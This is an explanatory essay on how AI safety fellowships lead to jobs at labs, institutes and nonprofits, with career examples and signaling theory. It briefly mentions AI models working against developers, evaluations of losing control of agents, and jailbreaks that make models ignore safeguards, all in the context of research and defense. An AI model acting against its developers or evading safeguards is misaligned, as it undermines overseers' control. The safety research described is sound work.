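# How AI safety fellows are hired by labs, institutes and research nonprofits

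## What safety fellowships are and why it is hard to say what gets fellows hired

AI safety research studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Researchers test what new models can do, examine their internal workings to learn how they produce outputs, and design safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against its developers. An AI safety fellowship is a funded program of roughly two to six months in which someone fairly new to the field carries out a research project under a mentor. The mentor is an experienced researcher who usually works at an AI company, a government institute or a nonprofit. Many fellows want a job like their mentor's when the program ends, and many find one, but it is harder to say why employers choose them.

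### What a fellow gets, and who might hire one

Safety fellowships provide money, computing power, supervision and contact with others in the field. Fellows in the January 2027 cohort of MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) will receive $6,400 a month, up to $16,000 a month of computing for technical projects, and housing, meals and travel. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, a fellow can expect at least an hour a week with the mentor and messages in between. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps keep projects moving. Fellows can ask these managers for career advice and help with applications (MATS, 2026). The 12 weeks end with a poster session attended by people from across the field, so fellows meet possible employers even if they aren't looking for them.

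Some of those employers are frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which employ their own safety researchers. Others are government institutes that examine the same models from outside. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organization inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has more than 100 technical staff and tests leading systems before and after release. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A third group is research nonprofits such as METR, which studies the most advanced AI agents to judge whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research, another frequent employer of fellows, no longer fits this group. It announced in January that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company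 with a public purpose written into its legal form (Apollo Research, 2026).

### Five programs

The nonprofit MATS Research runs MATS in Berkeley and London, with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and other employers. The main program usually lasts 12 weeks, though the autumn 2026 cohort lasted 10 as part of a move to three cohorts a year.

The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months, and its mentors are Anthropic researchers. Anthropic says they pitch project ideas, which fellows choose from and shape. Fellows work from shared offices in Berkeley or London, or remotely from the United States, Britain or Canada. Anthropic is a host employer, meaning an organization that runs a fellowship and may hire its own fellows. In its job listing, Anthropic asks for people who would be interested in a full-time role there but doesn't guarantee anyone an offer. The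 program has also expanded beyond its original subject. By September 2026 it had five tracks, including one for machine-learning systems and performance, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026).

Constellation runs Astra, and most of the fellows work at its research center in Berkeley. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, the program lasts five months and has mentors from Redwood Research, Truthful AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and many policy organizations. The current round runs from September 2026 to February 2027.

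LASR Labs is a 13-week, in-person program in London run by Arcadia Impact. Fellows work in teams of three or four, and each team writes one academic-style paper with a supervisor, typically from UK AISI, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research or a university.

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is the lightest commitment of the five fellowships. It is remote and lasts three months, at five to 20 hours a week. The nonprofit Kairos runs it, with mentors from Google DeepMind, UK AISI, Apollo Research, the policy institute RAND and many universities. SPAR is "funded" in a loose sense, since Kairos' job advertisement *Head of SPAR* mentions stipends for fellows only as an idea under consideration.

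MATS, Astra, LASR Labs and SPAR are independent programs, because the organization running each one is not the main intended employer of its fellows. But Constellation, which runs Astra, also handles applications for Anthropic's program and runs the Berkeley office where Anthropic's fellows sit. Joe Benton of Anthropic is listed as a mentor for both programs, with a note on Constellation's list that he takes part through Anthropic's own fellowship. People can also hold several roles over time. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, is both a former MATS fellow and a MATS mentor. When someone leaves one of these programs for a lab, it can be unclear which institution, if any, matched them with the lab.

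### The extension

Three months is a short time to learn a subject, finish a paper and find work, so several programs offer an extension, a further funded period after the main fellowship. At MATS it lasts six to 12 months and, according to MATS's *Winter 2026*, begins about two weeks after the main program. The stipend rises to $7,680 a month, and fellows may work from Berkeley, London or elsewhere. About three quarters of fellows continue into the extension. By MATS's own count, it makes up around 60% of all the time fellows spend in the program, so the name "12-week fellowship" is a little misleading.

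The extension gives a fellow who would otherwise finish in April with a half-written paper time to submit it, go through a slow hiring process and wait for a suitable vacancy. Without the extension, the fellow has to find an income at once and may apply for jobs before having anything to show. The extension also gives the mentor more time to assess the fellow. MATS heard in interviews with employers and funders in late 2025 that three-month projects often end too soon to distinguish researchers who are truly independent from those who do well only under close supervision.

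MATS requires a strong project and the mentor's endorsement for a place in the extension, and in recent cohorts it has accepted about 80% of applicants. Reviewers also assess each applicant's earlier milestones without knowing whose they are. A fellow whom an employer meets in month nine therefore already has a mentor's endorsement.

### Three explanations, and a fourth

One explanation for why fellows get hired is the program signal, which is what an employer infers about a candidate from their admission to a selective fellowship. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* describes screening applications, then giving a coding test and checking references, then using work tests (tasks that resemble the job) and an interview. The program has therefore already gathered much the same information that a lab would want when filling a research post. Even SPAR, which is open to undergraduates,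 admits only about one applicant in five, based on Kairos's figures of roughly 400 fellows and 2,000 applicants per round. An employer who knew nothing else about two candidates could reasonably start with the application from the one such a program had admitted. Economists have formally modeled when such inferences are sound.

Another explanation is the mentor tie, a working relationship with a mentor who can hire the fellow or vouch for them to an employer. After 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, MATS concluded that the dominant hiring signal was having worked with the candidate, or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, and that this outweighed credentials, interviews and even publications. The proposed reason is a shortage of supervisors. An organization with few senior people cannot spare them to train a weak hire, so it wants the best evidence it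 can get, and months of shared work are more informative than a CV. This is plausible, and the people interviewed were in a position to know. But MATS presents the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and arranging such working relationships is part of its own business.

Published papers are the third possible reason fellows get hired. A paper is public, and an employer can judge it without knowing anyone involved. LASR Labs is built on this idea, and says it helps fellows into full-time roles by giving them a published result and evidence that they can do research. An older post, *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, states the view most plainly. It calls most safety organizations' interviews meritocratic and advises candidates to do the kind of work they want to be hired for and put it where employers can see it. But the same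 passage recommends a MATS project with a suitable mentor as one way to do this, so the program and the mentor could also help explain why a fellow is hired.

Where most fellows in a program have a paper, merely having one can't do much to get a fellow hired over the rest of the cohort. According to Anthropic's job listing, over 80% of earlier fellows produced papers. A later Anthropic announcement, covering more than 200 fellows since early 2025, said over 65% had published work from the fellowship. (The figures cover different groups, and producing a paper is not the same as publishing it.) A paper could still set fellows apart from people outside the program, and a very good one could help more.

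Employers may instead be responding to the fellows' ability, which all three explanations leave out. Perhaps the fellows were strong already. LASR Labs has taken engineers with ten years at Google and people with doctorates in physics, some of whom would surely have found safety jobs by applying directly. If a program chooses people who would have done well anyway, their better outcomes are a selection effect, and the program could have an impressive record without changing anyone's prospects. Or perhaps the fellows became better researchers during the program. The employers MATS interviewed valued fellowships partly as a chance to develop research taste (a sense of which questions are worth pursuing), speed, communication and independence. In that case the program did cause the hiring, but by improving the fellows' ability, and a candidate who had learned the same skills elsewhere would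 do as well.

The best program for an applicant depends on which of these possibilities is true. If the program's name matters most, the most selective program is the best choice. If the connection to a mentor matters most, a less famous program with a mentor at the right employer would be better. If skill matters most, the quality of the supervision is more important than where the supervisor works.

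### One imagined fellow

Imagine a physics graduate who applies to a selective independent program in September. She passes a coding test, gets two good references, and is picked from a shortlist by a researcher at a frontier lab. She starts working with him in January. In April he endorses her for the program's extension, and in the summer they submit a joint paper, which a good conference accepts. His lab then advertises a job. He tells the hiring manager that she is the best of the six fellows he has supervised, she does well in the interviews, and the lab hires her.

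Every explanation is consistent with her case. A recruiter may have opened her application because of the program's name. The hiring manager may have relied on her mentor's reference, because the lab knew his standards and he had compared her with others. The interviewers may have read the paper and liked it. She may already have been good enough to pass the same interviews in September, or she may have learned what they test during the following year. Several of these can be true at once. For example, the program's name could have gotten her past the first screening but had no weight in the final decision.

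The facts about her also depend on one another. Her mentor helped decide her admission, as mentors generally do at MATS, where each research stream ranks its applicants, the applicants rank the streams, and a matching process uses both lists. Her place in the program therefore already reflects a mentor's judgment. She also needed his endorsement for the extension that gave her time to finish the paper. The paper may have begun as his idea, and a reader who did not know her would have trouble telling which parts were hers. (This would be harder still in a LASR team of three or four, and a supervisor's account of who did what would presumably be more useful.) If she had been a fellow at a host employer, the same organization would have admitted her, supervised her, read her drafts and made the offer, so these facts would be even harder to separate.

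Comparing a fellow with a rejected applicant doesn't show which part of the fellowship mattered, because the applicant lacks the program's name, the mentor and the paper. Comparing two fellows in the same cohort is better, because both have the program's name and perhaps only one has a mentor at a lab that is hiring. But stronger applicants probably get the more sought-after mentors and finish more papers, so selection affects this comparison too. A clean test would randomly assign mentors among equally qualified fellows, or show employers applications that are identical except for the fellowship, and count the offers.

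Nobody appears to have run an experiment of that kind on hiring in AI safety, so the evidence is indirect. Program documents and the careers of individual fellows come first. They show that a route into a job exists, but not how many people take it. Economic theory about what an employer should infer from a credential, a reference or a paper comes second. Experiments on references, referrals and job fairs follow. They have the random assignment that safety hiring lacks, but they come from other labor markets, with different workers and jobs. Hiring managers' statements and job advertisements, which concern safety hiring more directly, are next, followed by MATS's application records. *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, a MATS analysis of these records, examines the references that applicants listed for the summer 2026 cohort. It concerns entry to a fellowship, where many of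 the people choosing also work for safety employers. Fellows' own accounts of what helped them come next. The placement figures that programs and employers publish come last because they are the most quoted numbers in the field and the most exposed to the selection effect.

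## Routes from a fellowship to a job, in program documents and individual careers

Real careers are less straightforward than the imagined physicist's. Some fellows go to work for their mentor, others join an organization where their mentor has never worked, and a few start their own. Much of the public information about these careers comes from testimonials on program websites, and programs naturally pick people who did well and liked the program. Those people may also leave out rejections and failed interviews.

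### Joining the mentor's team

The most direct route is for the mentor to hire the fellow. After three months of supervision, a mentor knows what the fellow does when an experiment fails and how much help they need deciding what to try next, which an interview rarely shows. At a small nonprofit, the mentor may also make the offer. Other staff might still want a work test or an interview, but the mentor already has a good idea of whether the fellow can do research.

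Aryan Bhatt was an Astra fellow under Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and now runs a team there. In a testimonial for Constellation, Bhatt says Shlegeris taught him a lot about good research, which "eventually" led to a role at Redwood. There could have been a trial period, a rejection or a year of other work in between. Michael Chen worked with METR during Astra, joined its policy team immediately afterwards, and says the fellowship led directly to the job.

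Constellation intends Astra to lead to jobs. It tells applicants that it expects many fellows to join the participating organizations and that it connects others with employers across its network. Constellation says that on the technical side of the program, host organizations pitch projects to their fellows at the start. An organization with a vacancy therefore has a reason to pitch a project close to the work it is hiring for, though it's unclear whether any do.

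At a large company, a mentor probably has less freedom. Neel Nanda leads a Google DeepMind team that works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a neural network. He has mentored about 50 junior researchers, many of them through MATS. For the program that began in January 2026, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours on a research problem. He planned to take roughly 32 into a five-week online phase and had places for about eight in the 12-week in-person phase. Two of his former fellows, Arthur Conmy and Josh Engels, went on to work for him.

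We know more about why Engels got the job, because Nanda has explained it. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that Engels was doing a PhD in interpretability and had done fantastic work. Nanda was already convinced that Engels was excellent, and persuaded him to drop out a few years early and join the team. This is about as direct as evidence for a mentor tie gets, but it's hard to separate the tie's influence from that of Engels's papers. Engels had several good interpretability papers before becoming Nanda's fellow. Nanda works on the same subject and would probably have read them anyway, so he might have tried to hire Engels even if they had never worked together.

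Nanda may not have had the final say, either. In the same interview, he describes large organizations as places where many people hold delegated authority and others protect particular interests. He wasn't talking about recruitment, but his description probably applies to it too.

Conmy led a team under Nanda but has since left. According to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, he is now on the technical staff at Anthropic, after earlier jobs at Google DeepMind and Redwood. His own website still listed Google DeepMind as his employer in June 2026, so the move is probably recent. He is also now a MATS mentor, and plans to interview people from Nanda's selection round whom Nanda doesn't take on. This way, an applicant who narrowly misses a place with one mentor can be noticed by another at a different lab.

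Mentors also change employers, which can hide a connection. Evan Hubinger was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, when he supervised Johannes Treutlein at MATS in summer 2022. They wrote a paper together. Treutlein then started a PhD, Hubinger moved to Anthropic, and Treutlein has worked there too since 2024, according to MATS. Comparing Treutlein's current employer with his mentor's employer during the fellowship would miss this connection. Hubinger was already at Anthropic when he supervised Nina Panickssery in 2023, and she joined Anthropic after MATS. But her MATS project also produced a paper that won an award at a leading language-processing conference in 2024, so it's hard to say how much her mentor had to do with her hiring.

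### When the employer runs the fellowship

Anthropic has turned this kind of hiring into a program. Applicants go through much of what they would for a job: a reference check with the initial application, then technical assessments and interviews, and then a research discussion. Fellows are also matched with a project and a mentor. Constellation handles the applications, so candidates first deal with its staff. By default, Anthropic considers each candidate for all of its tracks, some of which may add their own assessments (Anthropic, 2026).

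The fellow then works 40 hours a week for four months, or nearly 700 hours in all, far longer than any ordinary interview process.

Anthropic's fellows mostly use outside tools, such as open-source models and the interfaces that labs sell to the public, so their mentors learn less about how they would cope with the company's internal code and systems. Anthropic sometimes uses a fellow's work itself, and then it has little need for conference reviewers to judge whether the work is good. For example, one fellow developed a way to respond quickly to new jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic describes the method as a key component of the safeguards it used under ASL-3, one of its stricter safety standards.

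Anthropic says that strong performance as a fellow may indicate a good fit for a full-time role, and it has reported making offers to between a quarter and a half of fellows in earlier cohorts. It doesn't describe what happens between a successful fellowship and an offer, so former fellows might sit the same interviews as everyone else, a shorter set, or none. It also doesn't name the fellows it hired, although it names the people who wrote some of the papers.

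The program also excludes some people whom Anthropic could employ, because the company can't sponsor visas for fellows, though it does for many full-time staff. A strong researcher without the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada would have to apply for a job directly or go through an independent program. Anthropic's fellows and its other recruits therefore come from different pools, which makes them harder to compare.

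In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a similar program, a pilot Safety Fellowship running from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Applicants must supply reference contacts, and fellows work with OpenAI mentors toward a substantial output such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. They get credits for using OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems. Unlike Anthropic's listing, OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention jobs. The first fellows are still in the program, so it's too early to know whether OpenAI will hire them.

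Constellation also answers applicants' questions about the OpenAI fellowship and offers the fellows desks in Berkeley. It lists OpenAI's Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak among Astra's mentors, with a note that they take part through OpenAI's own program. So one organization is involved in recruitment for Astra, Anthropic and OpenAI. If its staff remember someone as a good applicant to one program, that person could have an advantage in the next, though there is no public evidence either way.

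Google DeepMind doesn't appear to run its own safety fellowship, but its researchers mentor fellows in other organizations' programs. Victoria Krakovna of its AGI Safety and Alignment team, for example, mentors fellows in London through MATS. She would learn as much about a fellow as an Anthropic mentor does, but Google DeepMind has not publicly suggested that the mentoring might lead to a job.

### A recommendation to another employer

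Most mentors can't hire everyone they would like to, and some have no vacancies, but they can recommend a fellow to a colleague elsewhere. The colleague then has the opinion of someone who saw the fellow's work. The fellow usually still has to go through every remaining hiring stage, but their application may be read more carefully. This route is hard to document because a recommendation may be one line in an email or a remark over lunch, and neither person has much reason to publish it.

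Joseph Bloom's career may be an example. Nanda supervised Bloom at MATS, and Bloom now heads the Model Transparency team at UK AISI. Nothing public shows that Nanda recommended Bloom for the job, and Bloom had other qualifications. Before joining the institute, Bloom cofounded Decode Research, which builds research infrastructure for AI safety. Bloom had also maintained TransformerLens and written SAE Lens, two software packages for interpretability research that an employer could have inspected without consulting Nanda.

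Another of Nanda's former fellows, Alan Cooney, was an investment consultant and startup founder before entering safety and went on to lead the institute's Autonomous Systems team, according to MATS's *Alan Cooney*. Two team leaders may have come from Nanda's small groups because the institute values his opinion, because he selects people carefully, or because the institute was growing fast and needed this kind of researcher.

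Jay Bailey says that after MATS he got significantly further in organizations' hiring processes than before, and he later worked at UK AISI. If the program's name had only helped him get first interviews, he might have kept failing at the next stage. Getting further suggests that he had improved, had something better to show, or perhaps now had a reference from a mentor whom employers trusted, though he doesn't say which.

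Recommendations also help people move between fellowships. Constellation asks Astra applicants for at least two references and encourages them to include someone from its own network where possible. This is easy for a former SPAR fellow whose mentor belongs to that network, but an equally good engineer from outside the field may not know anyone to ask. Naci Cankaya was a SPAR fellow under Aaron Scher in spring 2025 and then a MATS fellow under Mauricio Baker, so an employer could have consulted two mentors about him. MATS now lists him at MIRI.

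### Merit and open competition at UK AISI

UK AISI is part of a government department, so it can't appoint someone just because a trusted researcher recommends them. British law requires civil service appointments to be "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition". The Civil Service Commission, the independent regulator, explains the phrase in its *Recruitment Principles 2018* (2018). Merit means choosing the best available person, judged against published criteria. Fairness means assessing candidates objectively, impartially and consistently. Openness means the department must advertise the job publicly and let anyone apply.

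Bloom has been a mentor at LASR Labs. Suppose a fellow he had supervised applied to join his team. The selection panel must have at least two members, and if Bloom were one of them, he would have to declare that he knew the applicant. The department would then decide what to do about it and keep a record. The rules wouldn't automatically remove him from the panel. The panel would have to collect broadly equivalent evidence about each candidate, and couldn't give anyone an advantage because of their affiliations or where their friends work. If some shortlisted candidates could meet key people in the department, even for an informal chat, the others would need the same opportunity. The panel would then rank the candidates it considered good enough and offer the job to the one at the top.

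A mentor can still tell a fellow that the job exists, explain what the team is like and encourage them to apply, since the Commission's principles don't seem to forbid any of that. A department can also keep a reserve list of good candidates for up to 12 months and appoint them to similar jobs without testing them again, so the fellow may get a second chance from the same competition.

In a post collected in *Joseph Bloom's Shortform*, Bloom told readers of the forum LessWrong that he was hiring scientists and engineers and asked them to apply. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an advertisement for his team with a June 2026 deadline, lists up to six stages: an application review, a screening call, a technical assessment, a research interview, a behavioral interview and a final interview with senior leaders. There is no separate stage for references, so a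 mentor's private opinion has no official place in the process. For scientists, the advertisement lists previous mentorship or training in technical safety as an optional advantage, with MATS as the example.

The law also lets the Civil Service Commission make exceptions to this procedure, and its *Exceptions* sets out ten categories. Two of them suit a new research institute, and both let a department appoint someone for up to two years. One covers temporary appointments when the need is too urgent, or the job too short, for a full competition to be practical. The other covers people with highly specialist skills whom a competition probably wouldn't find in time.

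UK AISI has used the exception for temporary appointments repeatedly. In 2024 it told the Civil Service Commission that the people it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals", described in its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), which let a department make several exceptional appointments on agreed conditions before it has identified the people. At UK AISI the conditions covered the type of role and how the institute recruited for it, including technical and behavioral interviews. The Commission was satisfied enough to expand the pilot and later offer the same arrangement to other organizations.

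The Civil Service Commission also publishes the names of the better-paid people whom departments appoint in this way. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) includes 15 appointments at the institute, dated April to October 2025. All were temporary 24-month appointments, ranging from the head of alignment and the chief information security officer to research and software engineers. Most new fellows would earn too little to be listed. The salary threshold was £88,000 in 2018, while the institute's lowest advertised level for Bloom's team pays £65,000 to £75,000. DSIT, the institute's parent department, said in its *Response* to questions about its use of exceptions since July 2024 that many of its recent exceptions were for technical staff at the institute.

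Exceptions probably make a recommendation more useful, because an employer that doesn't have to advertise needs another way to find candidates, and the obvious one is to ask researchers it trusts for names. The Commission doesn't describe how UK AISI found these people, so this is a guess about the institute. Anyone a mentor suggested would still have to interview, and the job would last two years at most unless the Commission agreed to extend it or the person won a permanent post in open competition.

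### Introductions by program staff

Program staff can put a fellow in touch with an employer even if the mentor does nothing. At Constellation, a talent mobilization team does this. The duties in Constellation's April job advertisement, *Talent Mobilization Program Manager* (2026), included helping fellows understand their options, making "warm introductions to hiring organizations", and handling the handover. The jobs could be full-time, contract, advisory or for a single project. The manager would also learn what different employers need and pass on suitable openings.

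What an employer learns from an introduction depends on who makes it. Constellation wanted someone with two to five years of experience in program management, consulting, recruitment or a related field. Such a person may be good at judging whether a fellow is reliable and what kind of work they want. But they probably can't judge whether the fellow's experiments were sound, so an employer shouldn't treat their introduction as a technical reference. It gets the fellow a conversation, and the fellow still has to go through the usual tests and interviews.

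The same manager might also handle logistics for the fellowship's application rounds. Staff who remember a fellow's application and have watched them for several months could match them to a job better than a recruiter with only a CV. Fellows who impressed the staff less might get fewer introductions and would have no way of knowing.

Neither the job advertisement nor Constellation's testimonials name a fellow who found work through a staff introduction. The closest example is Martin Soto, who joined UK AISI's technical staff after Astra and says that endless conversations with his mentor and everyone else at Constellation were a source of opportunities. More than 300 people visit the building each week, so many useful contacts may come from shared lunches rather than staff introductions.

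### Career fairs

A career fair requires less from everyone. The program invites employers, and fellows approach them. Employers form an impression of a fellow in a few minutes and may look out for their name later, but the fellow still has to go through every hiring step.

SPAR, whose fellows work remotely, holds its career fair online as part of a Demo Day. Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias (2025), in *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13*, describe a five-hour event in a virtual space where participants move around and talk. It featured more than 90 projects, with 90 minutes of posters followed by an hour of short talks. The career fair came next, open only to SPAR participants for the first half hour and to the public for the following hour. The employers included METR, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, MATS, Constellation and the AI Futures Project.

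In the half hour before the doors open to everyone else, a recruiter who spends five minutes with each person can meet only six. The posters may be more useful than the fair, since an employer who has spent ten minutes asking about someone's results has a reason to continue the conversation.

The previous spring's event was smaller, with just over 40 projects and a 90-minute fair that was open to the public throughout. SPAR (2025) listed eight organizations: METR, Safe AI Forum, Gray Swan AI, Constellation, Catalyze, MATS, Goodfire and Arcadia Impact. Constellation, MATS and Arcadia Impact run fellowships, so a good conversation at one of their stalls may be most likely to lead someone finishing a part-time program to another fellowship.

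Dave Banerjee had a project at that event on what it would cost to hack an AI chip. Constellation now lists a Dave Banerjee at IAPS, a policy research institute, as an Astra mentor. If he is the same person, as he presumably is, he went from mentee to mentor quickly. But IAPS wasn't among the employers listed for the fair, and nothing suggests that the fair helped him make that move.

SPAR doesn't report how many jobs came from either fair. Topaz and colleagues mention full-time offers to participants in past rounds, but they credit the research projects for them. The fair's effect would be difficult to count because a fellow might chat with METR in December, apply in March and get a job in June, and by then nobody could say whether the chat mattered. Fairs are unusually easy to test by experiment because an organizer can invite a random subset of people, and economists have done this in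 other labor markets.

### Founding the employer

Some fellows start a new organization instead of joining an existing one. The best-known example is Marius Hobbhahn, who was in the winter 2022–23 MATS cohort under Hubinger and went on to lead Apollo Research. In his testimonial for MATS, he says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the program. He explains that founders need to know and trust one another, and that it is hard to find people who share your research aims and whom you also enjoy working with. At MATS, he and others could get to know each other and watch each other's research progress without committing to anything.

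The other fellows mattered here, and the usual explanations for why fellows get hired give little weight to them. Hobbhahn should know how his founding team came together, but he is less able to know what would have happened without the fellowship. He had done a PhD in machine learning and was already working on alignment independently, and people like that sometimes start organizations without a fellowship.

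Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean first worked with Daniel Kokotajlo through the Astra fellowship. The three began a scenario about the near future of AI that they later published as *AI 2027*. After the fellowship, Lifland and Dean helped found the AI Futures Project. Thomas Larsen did MATS twice, continued his research at MIRI, and left to found an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy before joining the AI Futures Project as a researcher.

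Founders have to persuade funders rather than a hiring manager, and those funders may well ask the same mentors for their opinion. Programs have started to help founders. Constellation advises new founders on fundraising, hiring, communications and business operations, and MATS now has a track for people launching safety organizations, in which founders or current chief executives mentor some of the projects.

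New organizations also create jobs for later fellows. Apollo, for example, often hires them. The AI Futures Project had a place at SPAR's fair in December 2025, and Lifland, Dean and Larsen are all Astra mentors. Founders who met on a fellowship already know what one involves and probably know many of the mentors, so they may give more weight to the program's name and a mentor's recommendation than an ordinary company would.

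### Thirteen fellows out of 631

One person's career is enough to show that a route exists, but not how likely an applicant is to follow it. Chen went straight from working with METR to a job there, and Nanda hired a fellow he had supervised. MATS has had 631 participants since late 2021, and 13 of them (about 2%) have testimonials on its homepage. Many of the other 618 surely have good careers, but some surely had long, unsuccessful job searches, which a program has no reason to advertise.

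The testimonials aren't kept up to date. MATS lists Robert Krzyzanowski under Poseidon Research, but the text beneath describes him as an independent researcher. Cody Rushing appears under Redwood Research as an undergraduate who plans to continue working with Shlegeris "into the fall", with no year given. Neither entry shows when the person got a job, who else applied for it, or whether anyone recommended them. To learn how common each route is, someone would have to follow a whole cohort and ask every fellow how they first came into contact with each employer, including those that turned them down.

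Nanda had mentored about 50 junior researchers when he spoke to Wiblin. Seven of them were working at major AI companies, and not all seven worked for him. Some of the others were still students, and some may never have wanted a job at a company.

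## What economic theory predicts about signals, references and papers

An employer learns how good a researcher is by working with them, usually after hiring them. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer commits to a wage without knowing what work it will get in return. Before hiring, the employer can look only at things that tend to accompany good work, such as a degree, a reference or a place on a fellowship. Economists have modeled how much an employer should infer from each. Their models also suggest how a whole cohort's careers would look if employers cared mainly about the program, the mentor or the paper.

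### Admission as a signal

Spence's model has two kinds of worker. One kind is worth 1 to an employer and the other is worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. Workers can get education, which in this example doesn't make them any more productive. Each unit costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers half as much, counting time and effort as well as money.

Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least 1.5 units of education is worth 2 and everyone else is worth 1, and pays them accordingly. A less productive worker who bought 1.5 units would keep only 0.5 after costs, so they do better to buy none and earn 1. A more productive worker would keep 1.25, so they do better to buy the education. The employer's belief then proves right, and nobody has a reason to change.

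The education works as a signal because it is easier for good workers to get. If it were equally hard for everyone, both kinds of worker would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

A fellowship pays its fellows, so the relevant burden is the effort of getting in. Applicants learn the tools, build something to show, take the tests and perhaps apply again the next year. A strong applicant will probably need less preparation and fewer attempts. The signaling model doesn't fit perfectly, because its workers choose how much education to get, whereas MATS tests applicants and decides whom to admit, which makes admission more like an exam result.

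In Spence's example, any threshold between 1 and 2 units sorts the workers equally well. An employer that demands 1.9 units gets the same people as one that demands 1.1, but the workers pay more. If the two kinds are equally common, everyone is worse off than without the signal. The employer would then have paid everyone the average of 1.5, whereas now the less productive earn 1 and the more productive keep less than 1.5. Safety employers could cause a similar waste if they came to expect two fellowships instead of one. (The comparison is a bit harsh on fellowships, since fellows learn things and do useful research.)

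The model also allows an outcome in which every worker gets the education. The employer then learns nothing from it, but workers still have to get it because the employer would assume that anyone without it was less productive. Papers may have become a requirement of this kind in some fellowships.

### What a piece of evidence is worth

Spence describes hiring as revising probabilities, with an employer updating a belief about a candidate after seeing something new. The likelihood ratio measures how far the belief should move. It is the probability that a suitable candidate would have the evidence, divided by the probability that an unsuitable candidate would. Multiplying the original odds that the candidate is suitable by this ratio gives the new odds, so evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

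The numbers in this example are invented. An employer is considering 100 alumni of one program, of whom 40 meet the employer's standard and 60 don't. The odds that any one of them is suitable are therefore 2 to 3.

Now suppose a mentor strongly endorses one of them. This mentor endorses 50% of suitable fellows and 10% of unsuitable ones, so the likelihood ratio is 5. Multiplying the prior odds of 2 to 3 by 5 gives odds of 10 to 3, or a 77% probability that the fellow is suitable. Counting people gives the same answer, because the mentor endorses 20 of the 40 suitable fellows and 6 of the 60 unsuitable ones, and 20 out of 26 is 77%.

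A reference is much less useful when the professor praises most fellows, whether or not they are suitable. If 40 of 100 fellows are suitable, and a professor praises 90% of the suitable ones and 80% of the others, then 36 of the 84 people praised are suitable. The professor's praise therefore raises the probability that a fellow is suitable only from 40% to 43%. If 80% of suitable fellows and 60% of unsuitable ones produce a paper, having one raises the probability to 47%.

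| Evidence (invented numbers) | Suitable fellows who have it, out of 40 | Unsuitable fellows who have it, out of 60 | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being suitable with it | Chance of being suitable without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor's strong endorsement | 20 | 6 | 5 | 77% | 27% |
| Professor's praise | 36 | 48 | 1.1 | 43% | 25% |
| A paper | 32 | 36 | 1.3 | 47% | 25% |

A fellow gains only seven percentage points by having a paper but loses 15 by not having one. In a cohort where most people publish, a paper mainly keeps employers from suspecting that something went wrong.

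An employer can also learn only a limited amount from the fact that a candidate has a paper. Suppose 80 of the 100 imaginary alumni have one, close to the share in Anthropic's job listing. Even if all 40 suitable fellows are among them, the other 40 papers belong to unsuitable fellows, so an employer with no other information can't be more than 50% confident that a candidate with a paper is suitable. If 95% of suitable fellows and 90% of unsuitable ones produce papers, having a paper raises the probability that a candidate is suitable from 40% to only 41%.

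An employer can judge a fellow better by reading the paper. If one in ten suitable fellows writes an excellent paper, and only one in a hundred unsuitable fellows does, the likelihood ratio is 10 and the probability that a fellow with such a paper is suitable rises to 87%. An excellent paper is therefore stronger evidence than the mentor's endorsement, though very few fellows will have one.

The employer's starting estimate of 40% in this example already reflects the program's name. Suppose 1,000 people applied to the program and 100 of them met the employer's standard. The program admitted 50 of those 100 and 75 of the other 900, and the fellowship didn't improve any of them. Then 50 of the 125 fellows, or 40%, are suitable, compared with 10% of applicants. Admission therefore has a likelihood ratio of 6, slightly higher than that of the mentor's endorsement. But all the fellows have the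 program's name on their CVs, so even if it could help them reach a shortlist more than anything else, it wouldn't help an employer choose among them.

A mentor's endorsement is this informative only if the employer knows the mentor's standards. Suppose the employer has never heard of the mentor, who is equally likely to be as strict as the mentor above or as generous as the professor. On average, such a mentor would endorse 70% of suitable fellows and 45% of unsuitable ones, so an identically worded endorsement would raise the probability that a fellow is suitable to 51% instead of 77%. This is why it helps to have a calibrated reference, one from someone whose standards the employer knows and who compares the candidate with others.

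An employer can multiply likelihood ratios only when the pieces of evidence are independent of each other among suitable candidates and among unsuitable ones. On that assumption, a strong endorsement and a paper together would imply an 82% chance that the candidate is suitable. But mentors often suggest the project and help write the paper, and they may endorse a fellow because the paper turned out well. If this mentor endorsed only fellows who had finished papers, the paper would add nothing to the endorsement. An employer who counted the imagined physicist's famous program, enthusiastic mentor and conference paper at full value would be too confident about her.

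### Referrals and acquaintances

A referral can be informative even if the referrer has no opinion of the candidate's work. *Social Networks and Labor-Market Outcomes* (Montgomery, 1991) assumes that people tend to know others of similar ability. A firm knows which of its employees are good because it has watched them work, and it can guess that the good employees' contacts are good too. For example, if half of all candidates are good but four out of five of a good employee's contacts are, the firm should prefer one of those contacts to a stranger.

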